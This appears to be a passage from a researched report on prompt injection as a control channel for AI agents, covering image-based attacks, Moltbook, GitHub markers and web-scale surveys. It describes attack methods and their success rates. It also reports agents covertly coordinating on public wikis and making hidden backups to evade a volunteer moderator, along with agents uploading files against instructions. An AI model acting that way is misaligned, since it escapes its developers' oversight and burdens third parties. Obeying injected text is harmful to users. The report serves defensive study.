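It would not have protected Cline, however, because the title of the stranger's issue was visible. The pull request title that Guan used against Claude was visible too. A search for hidden text would miss both, so the true number of attacks on GitHub is probably higher than 43.

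Most of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found was not hostile. About two-thirds of their 2,281 findings were markers that projects leave for their own agents, to record which agent has taken a task, hand work over or give instructions. Use of these markers grew fivefold in four months. In effect, such a project already runs a control channel through public comments, which its agents come back to read. Anyone who can comment can imitate a marker. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check.

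Unlike in the other attacks, an attacker who forged a marker wouldn't have to persuade the model to abandon its task, because following markers is part of that task. Training a model to resist suspicious instructions might therefore do little good. A more promising defence is for the project's software to check which account posted a marker before any agent acts on it.

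## Images that carry instructions to AI systems

Many AI agents take in images as well as text. An agent that operates a computer usually works from screenshots, so every image on the page it has open becomes part of its input. The vision-language model that handles this input converts images into the same sort of numerical representation it uses for words and processes the two together, so an instruction can reach the model through an image.

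Researchers have studied two kinds of image that carry instructions to AI systems. The first contains text that a model can read but a person is unlikely to notice, because it is very faint or appears only after software shrinks the picture. The second need not contain any text. Someone alters its pixels in a pattern calculated for a particular model, and the model responds as if it had received an instruction. A person sees an ordinary picture, perhaps with some odd texture.

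The pictures in the HAMMERTOSS and Twitter meme cases held data for a program to extract, but when an image is aimed at an AI system, the model itself interprets it.

### The first altered images

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) altered pictures and sound recordings to steer two small open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. In one example, a user asked LLaVA to describe a picture that carried an instruction to talk like a pirate. The model's first reply included the instruction where the user could see it, so the attack was not well hidden. The instruction then stayed in the conversation history and influenced later answers.

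The researchers needed full access to the models' internals, which anyone has with an open model. They published example conversations but no success rates. They also tried writing the instruction in the picture, which did not work. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) may explain why. All the models it tested could read words in a picture, but only the larger ones followed instructions written there. Written instructions seem to have become a threat as models improved.

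In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether an altered picture could spread from one agent to another. They simulated agents built on LLaVA-1.5, each with an album of recent images. In every round the agents chatted in pairs, and one of each pair chose an image from its album, asked about it and passed on a copy. The researchers designed their image so that agents would choose it over others and then produce a particular harmful text. They put it in the album of one agent out of 256. By the 16th round, 88 to 94 per cent of the agents had produced the text, depending on the set-up, and by the 24th more than 99 per cent had.

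The paper's title refers to a million agents, and in a simulation of that size, nearly all of them produced the text within 32 rounds. But to save computing time, the researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums. By their formula, starting from one album would have taken about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions. The claim about a single starting point is therefore plausible, but they did not test it with a million agents.

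The formula also shows that the image dies out if an agent's chance of losing it in a given round is at least half a questioner's chance of passing it on. The threshold is half because an agent carrying the image asks the questions in only half its chats, on average, and can pass the image on only in those chats. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets this condition.

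An attacker's image that stays in an album can steer an agent in later chats. But the instruction in it never changes, so the attacker would need another image to give a new one.

### Altered images in posts and web pages

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a whole computer. They put altered images in a desktop wallpaper and in a post on the social network Bluesky, where an agent might capture them in a screenshot. The agents used open Llama 3.2 Vision models in a Windows test environment. An attack counted as successful if the model produced, word for word, a short program to overload the computer's memory or open a pornographic website.

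An image prepared for one user request and one screen worked every time on that combination but never on a different screen. Images prepared with 12 requests and 12 screens at once also worked on new requests and screens. They worked every time with the model on its most predictable setting, and 75 to 90 per cent of the time on a more random one.

Bigger changes made the attack less reliable. When the agent used different software to identify the buttons and text on the screen, its success rate ranged from 24 to 98 per cent. In another test, the user asked for a summary of the latest posts on Bluesky, and the agent had to open a browser and find the site first. The image worked on new screens 38 to 67 per cent of the time in this test.

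These results depend on the attacker having access to the model's internals. One image worked on all three Llama models the researchers had prepared it for, but not on a fourth from the same series. The researchers also assumed that the malicious post would be the first in the feed. They added the image to screenshots rather than posting it on Bluesky, so the test doesn't show whether it would still have worked after being uploaded.

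Aichberger and colleagues argue that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, an attack with a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of machines. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to people whose agents run on a model the attacker prepared for. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the image, spreading it like a computer worm, though they did not test this.

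Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, came closer to real conditions by putting altered images on working web pages, using a site they had published through GitHub and a local copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. In 600 cases, they attacked five open models with images prepared for each model. The models produced the attacker's command in 84.5 per cent of cases. The agent's software accepted the command as an action in 47 per cent, and the command had the intended effect in 20.3 per cent.

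The gap between the first and last figures matters because some earlier studies counted only what a model wrote. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the command every time, but the attack never had its intended effect. With Qwen3.5-4B, the attack worked in 56 per cent of cases. In one of these, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then resumed the software installation its user had requested. A user who checked only whether the installation had worked might not have noticed the attack.

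The image produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts in its original position, but in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions. Someone who posts a picture on another company's site usually can't control exactly where it appears on a stranger's screen, so the method is much less practical on a social network than on a page the attacker designs.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

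AI products often shrink large images before passing them to the model, and the user may never see the smaller version. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once a product shrinks them.

In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, which sent data from the user's calendar to the researchers' email address. The user didn't have to confirm this, because the default settings for Gemini CLI's connection to Zapier, an automation service, approved every action. The attack also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI product from another company. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user the original picture while the model received the altered one.

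The researchers had to work out how each product resized images, and the user had to supply the file. The researchers did not publish success rates. They advised developers to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and to show users exactly what the model receives. Their strongest recommendation was that text in an image should never start a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. This would also help against the other attacks, since it doesn't depend on detecting the malicious image.

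Later studies report different success rates for the method. *Chameleon* (2025) reports 87 to 91 per cent with only ordinary access to the model. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 58.75 per cent on four closed models in November 2026, but only when the pictures were drastically shrunk. The average fell to 17.68 per cent when the pictures were 128 pixels wide and to 5.60 per cent at 336 pixels, which is still fairly small. These lower rates do not show that the products in the 2025 demonstrations are now safe, because Trail of Bits had tailored its pictures to each product's resizing.

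### Written text and the commercial models of 2026

In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a second attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, which they had earlier steered with a Reddit comment. This time the instructions were in faint text, almost invisible on the page, and Comet followed them when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. Chaikin and Sahib told Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. Their post doesn't mention a success rate or a fix.

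In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each of 100 tasks, the model received a picture of a document and an ordinary question about it. The attacker tried to make the model either reveal private details from its developer's instructions or use a tool exactly as the attacker wanted.

The researchers tried three methods of altering pictures' pixels, all of which relied on other models to work out the changes. Two never worked, and the third succeeded in at most 10 per cent of cases. The earlier results on open models therefore don't seem to carry over to commercial models whose internals are secret.

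Plainly worded instructions in the picture did only slightly better, with a top score of 18 per cent. But when Chen and colleagues had another AI model keep revising the wording, with up to 1,600 attempts per picture, the attack got GPT-5.5 and Claude to misuse a tool in 47 per cent of cases and Gemini in 85 per cent. All three revealed private details at least 90 per cent of the time.

These high rates come from tests in which the attacker knew the user's question and could practise on the same model. When the researchers reused the wording with a different picture and question, tool misuse fell from 47 to 30 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 85 to 56 per cent for Gemini. They also supplied each picture as part of the user's message, whereas an agent that finds a picture while browsing may receive it as tool output. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well in that case, but they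 did not test this.

Their work on OpenClaw comes closest to a control channel. They simulated an agent in a Discord chat channel, where a stranger tried to make it overwrite a settings file that it loads at every launch. Text messages alone never worked with GPT-5.5 and worked in 32 per cent of cases with Gemini. Adding a picture raised the success rates to 90 and 100 per cent. The researchers then used one of the pictures on a real OpenClaw agent. After it had changed the file, another message in the same channel got it to download and run a script. The changed file thus let an outsider give the agent a further order, although the researchers demonstrated only one.

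### The effect of compression and resizing

Sites and apps often compress or resize pictures, which can blur small text and disturb altered pixels. Chen and colleagues measured how this affected their written instructions, which were normally easy to read. They also tested very faint text. The table shows how often each model misused a tool in these tests.

| Change to the picture | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
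|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Resolution halved, then restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Text almost the colour of the page | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Compression and resizing reduced the danger but did not remove it. With GPT-5.5 and Claude, the attack failed completely when the text was faint enough for a person to miss. This is reassuring only if someone looks at the picture, and people often use agents to avoid looking at everything themselves. The wording was also not revised to cope with these changes, so a persistent attacker might do better.

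There is less evidence about altered pixels. Gu and colleagues designed some of their images to withstand compression, resizing and flipping, and allowed larger alterations. These changes slowed the spread among the simulated agents, but about 90 per cent still became infected. Liu and colleagues blame some of their failures on the way browsers display, crop and compress images, but did not measure each effect separately. Aichberger and colleagues suggest compressing images again as a partial defence, but warn that this could make agents worse at reading the screen.

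None of these studies posted pictures on a large social network and measured how many still worked after the site had processed them. The picture sent to the real OpenClaw agent passed through Discord, but one success is little evidence of what would happen on other sites. Platforms can't assume that shrinking pictures makes them safer, because shrinking reveals the instructions in the Trail of Bits attack.

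### No reported victims

All of the attacks reported in these publications were tests or demonstrations by researchers, rather than attacks on real victims. Criminals may have had little reason to use images, since an ordinary comment or a hidden line of text is easier to create and can reach agents that don't process images.

Such an attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards. A saved copy of the original picture might show nothing unusual if the instructions appeared only after the product shrank it. An investigator would need the exact version that reached the model and, if the attack relied on altered pixels, probably the same model to test it on.

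## Moltbook and DseWiki, two public sites where agents read one another

Someone who leaves instructions in a comment or a picture usually has to wait for an agent to find them. The wait is shorter on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, because its members return on a schedule to read one another's posts. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. Strangers have tried to manipulate the agents on Moltbook. No outside attacker was involved at DseWiki, where the agents wrote the messages themselves.

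### Why agents keep returning to Moltbook

Moltbook resembles Reddit but is meant for agents only, though people can watch. Its members post, comment and vote on thousands of small discussion boards, on subjects from philosophy to cryptocurrency. Many of the agents run on the OpenClaw assistant.

An owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing a skill. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that the skill encourages the agent to add the site to its standing tasks, which run every 30 minutes by default. At each check-in, the agent downloads a file of suggested activities from Moltbook and fetches the newest posts.

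Moltbook agents return to the site because their owners set them up to, which gives an attacker the repeated reading that a control channel needs. Johann Rehberger, by contrast, had to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory before it would return to GitHub for new orders. On Moltbook, an outsider can change the orders by posting again, but each new order must succeed as a separate injection unless an earlier one altered the agent's memory or settings. Tran (2026) notes in *Lessons from Moltbook* that one agent's output becomes another's input, so a single injection could spread through the network.

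The file of suggested activities is also a control channel, although a legitimate one. Moltbook's operators can edit it, and agents will read the new version at their next check-in. An owner whose agent joins therefore has to trust the operators' intentions and the site's security.

Agents returned regularly but might not see a given post. When Zenity's researchers studied the site a few weeks after it opened, cryptocurrency spam was arriving every few seconds, and an ordinary post dropped out of the 15 newest in less than a minute. An agent that checked in every half-hour would probably miss it. Some popular posts, however, had been at the top of the list for more than 17 days, and agents fetched them repeatedly. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* attributes the site's huge comment counts to this re-reading rather than to a large number of active members.

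### Who was behind the accounts

Moltbook had about 1.5 million registered accounts within weeks, but they belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Tran takes these figures from Wiz, a cloud security company that found the site's database exposed to outsiders. The database contained the tokens that agents used to prove their identity. Anyone with an agent's token could act as that agent, including by editing its posts.

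For a short time, an outsider could have rewritten a popular post that agents were already rereading. Tran does not report that anyone did, and Moltbook has since fixed the vulnerability.

People could also post through their agents openly. An owner can tell an agent to publish an exact text, or write a program that posts under the agent's name. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by the security company 10a Labs, describes two spam campaigns that produced about 5,000 posts in one minute at their peak. It argues that a malicious post is equally dangerous whether a person or an agent wrote it. That is true for the agent that reads the post, but who wrote it matters more to a moderator, because closing one account achieves little if the same person has 87 others.

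Simon Willison, who coined the phrase "lethal trifecta", was worried about Moltbook from the start. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought it the likeliest candidate for a "Challenger disaster", meaning one like the loss of the space shuttle in 1986, when managers ignored safety warnings. He considered prompt injection the most obvious risk.

### Counting the attempts

Within days of Moltbook's launch, Riegler and Gautam, two researchers at Simula in Oslo, made the first count of posts containing instructions aimed at the agents reading them. In *RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), they examined 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first 72 hours and found 506 such posts, or 2.6 per cent. The most active account had published 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates, asking agents to vote for the post and follow another account.

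Riegler and Gautam seem to have found the attempts with software that searches for certain text patterns. They describe in detail how they measured the mood of posts, but give no error rate for detecting injections, so some of the 506 may be harmless posts that quote an injection or warn about one. They also call the manipulation techniques "effective", but their data can't show this because they include only posts, comments and votes, with no record of what an agent did after reading an injection.

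They also exaggerate when they call the silent accounts a "dormant botnet." The posts they collected, nearly half of the site's total, came from only 8,827 agents, and an injection can't reach an account that never checks in.

Riegler and Gautam also found that one account wrote 61 per cent of one kind of injection, or 17 of 28 comments. They counted these comments separately from the 506 posts, so the figure does not support Tran's retelling that one malicious actor was responsible for most of the injection activity.

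*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) covers a much larger collection. Keane, a master's student at the National College of Ireland, gathered 47,735 posts and comments from Moltbook in February and later expanded the collection to 137,014. Keane used software to search the text for keywords in seven categories and adjusted the search based on a manual review of 500 items. The search flagged 13,799 items in the expanded collection, or 10.07 per cent.

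Keane gives a rate of 18.85 per cent for the first collection and attributes the later fall to a single account that was unusually active at the time. The paper's own counts contradict this. It lists 4,209 injections among the first 47,735 items, which is 8.8 per cent, so the rate later rose slightly. The figures for the active account are also inconsistent. It wrote 1,137 injections in the first collection, but its reported 3.1 per cent share of those in the larger one would be only about 430, and its total can't shrink as the collection expands.

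Keane also compares platforms, with rates that range from 0.5 to 18.85 per cent. The paper calls them four platforms, but there are three, because Moltbook appears twice:

- Clawk had a rate of 0.5 per cent in about 10,000 items.
- 4claw had 2.51 per cent in about 5,000.
- Moltbook had 10.07 per cent in the larger collection and a stated 18.85 per cent in the smaller one.

The top of the range should therefore be about 10 per cent. Keane concludes that a platform's design is the main influence on how many injections it attracts. That may be right, but three platforms are too few to separate design from other differences, such as how many spammers had noticed each site.

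In the first collection, 65 per cent of the flagged items told the reader to adopt another identity, and 17 per cent were advertising. Only 4 per cent, or 168 items, were direct commands to perform a task, the category closest to orders in a control channel. That is about one in every 280 items Keane collected.

In a more careful count of explicit attacks, 10a Labs had a language model classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. The model rated 18.28 per cent as harmful in some way. Most of these were insults or manipulative rhetoric, which the researchers admit the model probably flagged too often. The model put 3,378 posts, or 1.48 per cent of the total, in the most serious category, which covers scams, password theft and commands meant to compromise the reader's computer. A security expert reviewed the posts the model flagged as malicious.

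In a fourth study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), Manik and Wang of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute used a word list to count a broader category, posts that urged the reader to do something. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), a review of the early research on Moltbook, reports that they found this in 18.4 per cent of 39,026 posts. Many of these were presumably ordinary advice, since agents on the site often explain to one another how to set up a tool.

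| Study | Material | What it counted | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Instructions aimed at agents | Apparently text patterns | 2.6% |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Seven kinds of injection, including advertising | Keywords | 10.07% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | Explicit attacks and scams | Language model and expert review | 1.48% |
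| *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* | 39,026 posts | Any language urging an action | Word list | 18.4% |

The figures close to 18 per cent in three of the studies match only by coincidence. One is the share of harmful posts of all kinds, another is the share of posts urging any action, and the third appears to be an error by Keane. The figures in the table differ mostly because the studies counted different things, although the mix of posts also changed quickly. Harmful content reached 66.71 per cent at the busiest times, according to the review of early research.

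The 1.48 per cent figure is the best estimate of how common serious attacks are, because an expert checked them. Even at that rate, an agent that read 15 new posts every half-hour would see about ten malicious ones a day if they were evenly spread.

### Whether the agents obeyed

All four studies counted attempts, but none recorded what agents did after reading them. Manik and Wang suggest that future research add logs of agents' actions. They did examine replies, and found that risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw warnings from other agents. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent could follow an instruction without replying, and the replies would not show it.

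Zenity Labs, which sells security for AI agents, tested directly whether agents would do what Moltbook posts told them to. Its researchers published posts that encouraged agents to open a link to a harmless page that recorded each visitor's IP address. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries.

The test shows that strangers' posts could get many agents to act outside Moltbook. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored them. Counting addresses also isn't quite the same as counting agents, because two agents in one office can share an address, one agent can change address, and people or automated crawlers can open a public link. Zenity's conclusion refers to "hundreds" of active agents, a little lower than its headline figure.

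Opening a link is also a small request that agents carry out all the time, and an agent that opened one might still have refused to hand over a password. In private tests that Zenity ran beforehand, agents using several current models largely ignored simple injections. Ye and colleagues similarly found that most models resisted plainly worded attacks.

The researchers asked for one action and gave the same agents no further orders, so they demonstrated reach but not continuing control. They also noticed other agents republishing versions of their posts. If an attacker's post spread this way, deleting the original would not remove the copies.

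By the time of Zenity's test, Moltbook limited established accounts to one post every 30 minutes and suspended accounts for repeating posts, for a day the first time and a week the second. These rules would have stopped the account that published 59 duplicates in January, but they are less of an obstacle to someone with dozens of accounts.

### The moderator of DseWiki

DseWiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents began posting there on 24 May 2026. They were doing timed tasks that involved looking up facts online, and they left answers and links for one another. OpenAI had not meant the agents to be able to write to the web.

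*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. The agents kept using the wiki, and from 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute. The moderator went on deleting pages, working in alphabetical order. On 19 June the agents noticed the pattern and began making backup copies with names that the moderator would reach last. One agent posted a notice telling the others where to look if a page disappeared.

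The moderator found the problem within ten days, faster than most of the platforms in the malware cases did. But the moderator was a volunteer deleting pages by hand and could not keep up, and the deletions had no effect on the agents.

On 21 June, internet addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco appeared in the wiki's records for the first time, and whoever was using them browsed the site as a person would. The editing stopped abruptly the next day. Outside researchers who later studied the records inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the activity and shut the agents down. That is the most likely explanation, although OpenAI has not said when it found out. A last burst of edits on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July, so the shutdown may not have covered every agent.

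The agents' main activity on DseWiki lasted just over four weeks. Some reports say they used it for two months, but the period is close to that long only if it starts with test edits on another wiki on 11 May and ends with the burst in July.

### How outside researchers found the posts

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale Collective published their report on DseWiki on 4 September. They had started looking for AI agents on the open internet after a separate group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They asked a language model to suggest kinds of websites that agents might be able to use, and checked examples of each. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* dates the discovery to late August.

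In most of the older malware cases, analysts took a program apart and used its rule for locating the post to find it themselves. Von Arx and colleagues had no program to examine and instead searched likely sites for the messages. They succeeded partly because the agents had made no effort to hide who they were. The agents posted in readable language under more than 3,700 names, and roughly half of the accounts referred to OpenAI. Messages written to look like ordinary wiki edits would have been much harder to find this way.

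An account name such as "OpenAIResearcher" is weak evidence of who runs the account, since anyone can choose it. The researchers also found that 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which many companies besides OpenAI use. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) lists two stronger clues: traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT, and the visits from OpenAI's own addresses. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

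The researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild the pages the moderator had deleted, and they published the data so that others could check their work. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical study of the same data, reports that every unexplained zero in its early results came from a programming error.

Reports of the incident give three different totals, which mostly describe different things:

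- Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, which is a minimum.
- The researchers counted roughly 17,000 agent edits on DseWiki.
- They counted roughly 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined, including several other wikis.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the German wiki's count by attributing all 18,000 to it.

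The total has probably grown since. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers began finding more sites within hours of publication. By 9 September they had found at least 12, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Agents had made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. They had also exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa on some simple text-sharing sites. Even if a moderator had cleared DseWiki completely, the agents could still have met on other sites.

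### What kept the agents coming back

DseWiki had every part of a control channel except an outsider giving orders. Agents returned to a public page, read text that their developer had not written and changed what they did as a result. Anyone could edit the wiki, so a stranger could have joined in, though none of the published accounts mentions one who did.

It is still unclear how so many separate agents came to use the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the agents were in training at the time, and that the training may have rewarded those that used the wiki, so that later versions had already learned its location. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If Willison is right, removing the pages would not have stopped agents from trying to use the site, because its location would have been in the model itself.

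*More than Independent* (2026) tests another part of the explanation. The researchers could not rerun the real incident, so they had up to 16 copies of a model play a quiz game with access to a simplified wiki. The copies' tendency to choose the same page without consulting one another made them more likely to cooperate in secret. Precedent also had this effect, as a copy that had an answer posted it more often after reading what others had posted.

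If agents on real sites behave the same way, early deletion should help more than late deletion, because it removes the examples that encourage others to post. But the moderator's clean-up on 2 June was fairly early, and activity still grew sharply two weeks later. The simulated wiki also had no search or list of recent changes, which would help agents find one another's pages.

### The dispute over disclosure

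OpenAI did not tell the public about the wiki until others had. In its first response, before it had seen the researchers' report, it said it could not comment meaningfully but disputed that the activity amounted to hacking. The next day it explained why it had treated the case as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rather than as a security incident.

OpenAI argued that the July breach had affected the security of two companies, so it had followed the usual procedure for a security incident and disclosed the breach the next day. OpenAI thought the wiki posts resembled behaviour it had already described in its research publications, where it had historically reported misalignment. It also said that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting such cases, and that its own practices needed to expand.

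This distinction has some merit, because the agents wrote on a site that accepts edits from anyone, and nobody has reported that they stole private data from it. But the argument mainly reflects the developer's side. A volunteer spent part of June cleaning up after OpenAI's agents, and the owners of the other sites had no reason to check their pages until the story broke. A short public notice in June could have told them what to look for.

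Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls OpenAI's conduct a cover-up. He points out that after the July breach, members of Congress asked the company about other incidents, and that its reply of 31 August did not mention the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that Pat Ryan, one of those members, said OpenAI had refused to answer their questions.

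Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI replied that it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison calls this denial "quite narrow" but also finds a cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites the whole time.

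Von Arx doubts that the July breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. This is hard to judge because the agents responsible for the breach used a different message board, which Willison dates to early May, before the wiki activity stopped. A wider internal search in June might have uncovered that board, but public disclosure alone would not have.

The law may not have required OpenAI to disclose the wiki publicly. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States would not cover such events. In Europe, OpenAI has signed a code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category. Reports under the code also go to the authorities rather than the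 public. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so it is unclear whether European officials knew before the public did.

OpenAI published its reporting framework on 17 September, together with reports of six more incidents. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) points out that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still choose what to leave out. Two of the six incidents resembled the events at DseWiki. In one, agents used an internal software repository to exchange progress reports and requests for help. In the other, agents that had been told to use only files on their own computers uploaded the files to public websites so that other agents could read them.

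## How many hidden instructions the open web contains

The researchers who found the DseWiki posts checked the kinds of sites where agents might gather. Two other teams searched a large part of the public web for text addressed to AI systems. In the one survey that gives counts, such text appeared on roughly one page in 124,000. Most of it was on site owners' own pages, and many of the owners seem to have been joking or trying to stop AI companies from copying their work.

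### Two searches of Common Crawl

Both teams used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a new snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. In a survey published in April 2026, Google used software to find pages containing well-known injection phrases. It then used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results. Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the numbers behind that percentage, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

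Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million sites, for 3,963 phrases. After review, they accepted 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as real instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages, or one in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would come across one such page about every four months.

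The paper's headline total is higher, at 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages, because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers. The researchers retrieved those pages only because they matched a phrase, so the results add examples but don't help estimate how common hidden instructions are.

The 15,387 instructions probably come from far fewer people. With small variations, 54 basic wordings account for 95 per cent of the total. One wording appears on 1,018 sites, half of those affected, and almost always only once per site. That looks like the work of one operator or one piece of shared software. A single site had 2,180 instructions.

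The review was also less strict than it sounds, because Khodayari and colleagues accepted every match in an HTTP header, a part of the server's reply that browsers don't display, without checking each one. Headers contain 7,887 of the instructions, just over half. They call this choice conservative, although a conservative count would leave out doubtful cases. Most of the header matches are probably real, since a phrase telling a model to disregard its instructions is unlikely to appear there by accident.

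Other features of the method make the count too low. The search looked only for known phrases, almost all in English, and did not cover images. It would also miss a site that shows its instructions to AI agents but sends an ordinary page to Common Crawl. The researchers therefore describe their total as a lower bound.

### Why scanning produces so many false alarms

Suppose that one page in 100,000 contains a hidden instruction, which is close to the measured rate, and that a detector catches all of these pages but wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000. In a million pages, it would find 10 real instructions and raise about 1,000 false alarms, even though it would classify 99.9 per cent of pages correctly.

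More generally, the number of false alarms for each true find is approximately

f ÷ (p × s)

where f is the share of harmless pages that the detector flags, p is the share of pages that carry an instruction, and s is the share of those that the detector catches. In the example, f is 0.001, p is 0.00001 and s is 1. Since s can't go above 1, the only way to improve the result is to reduce f. For true finds to equal false alarms, the detector could flag only one harmless page in 100,000.

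A second check can remove most false alarms, which explains why both teams worked in stages. If it rejected 99 per cent of them and kept all the true finds, each million pages would produce about 10 false alarms and 10 true finds. The gain is smaller if the second check tends to wrongly flag the same pages as the first.

The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues did far better than the imaginary detector. It wrongly flagged only about one page in 112,000, though more than half of the pages it matched (10,674 of 20,350) turned out to be harmless. The rate was this low because the search looked for very specific wording, so it would miss an attacker who used different words. A detector meant to catch unfamiliar attacks would presumably make more mistakes.

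Many false alarms come from text written by people trying to prevent these attacks. Google found that a simple search mostly turned up research papers, educational posts and security articles. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, explains that writers who warn about an attack quote the same phrases that give it away. A program that only compares text can't tell these quotations from real commands.

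A March 2026 report by Unit 42 is even harder for a scanner to classify. It quotes many attacks and opens with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the examples. A scanner would have to recognise that the quoted commands aren't aimed at the agents reading the page, and that the note is a real instruction to them but a helpful one.

Sewani recommends checking whether the text is concealed and whether it addresses an AI system directly or appears as an example. Concealment is a useful clue, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, programmers' comments and descriptions for search engines. Site owners had hidden many of the others with page styling. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they could confirm that only 236 of the 15,387 instructions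 were visible to a person, although another 1,583 had disappeared by then.

But Unit 42 found visible text to be the most common method in its data, at 37.8 per cent. The two teams collected pages differently, and Unit 42's categories don't include headers, which may explain part of the gap. A scanner that looked only for concealed text could miss more than a third of the attacks Unit 42 saw. It would also raise false alarms, because web designers often hide text for good reasons, such as to provide labels for blind people's screen readers.

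A language model can take more of the context into account, and Google used Gemini in this way. However, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, a page might mislead the model that is checking it. Running a model on more than a billion pages would also cost far more than a phrase search, so a cheaper filter has to run first, and the model never checks the pages that filter misses.

### What the instructions ask for

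Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. Some have more than one, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
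| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

The paper classes the first group as offensive, which makes the web look more hostile than it probably is. The great majority of these instructions are requests for nonsense. The most common wording in the whole collection, with 3,504 examples, is a request for random numbers. Such a request benefits the writer only by spoiling a copy of the page, and its most likely target is a program copying the site without permission, so an owner who puts one on their own page is arguably defending it. A more worrying subgroup of 157 instructions is meant to make the system run commands, some of which would delete files or databases.

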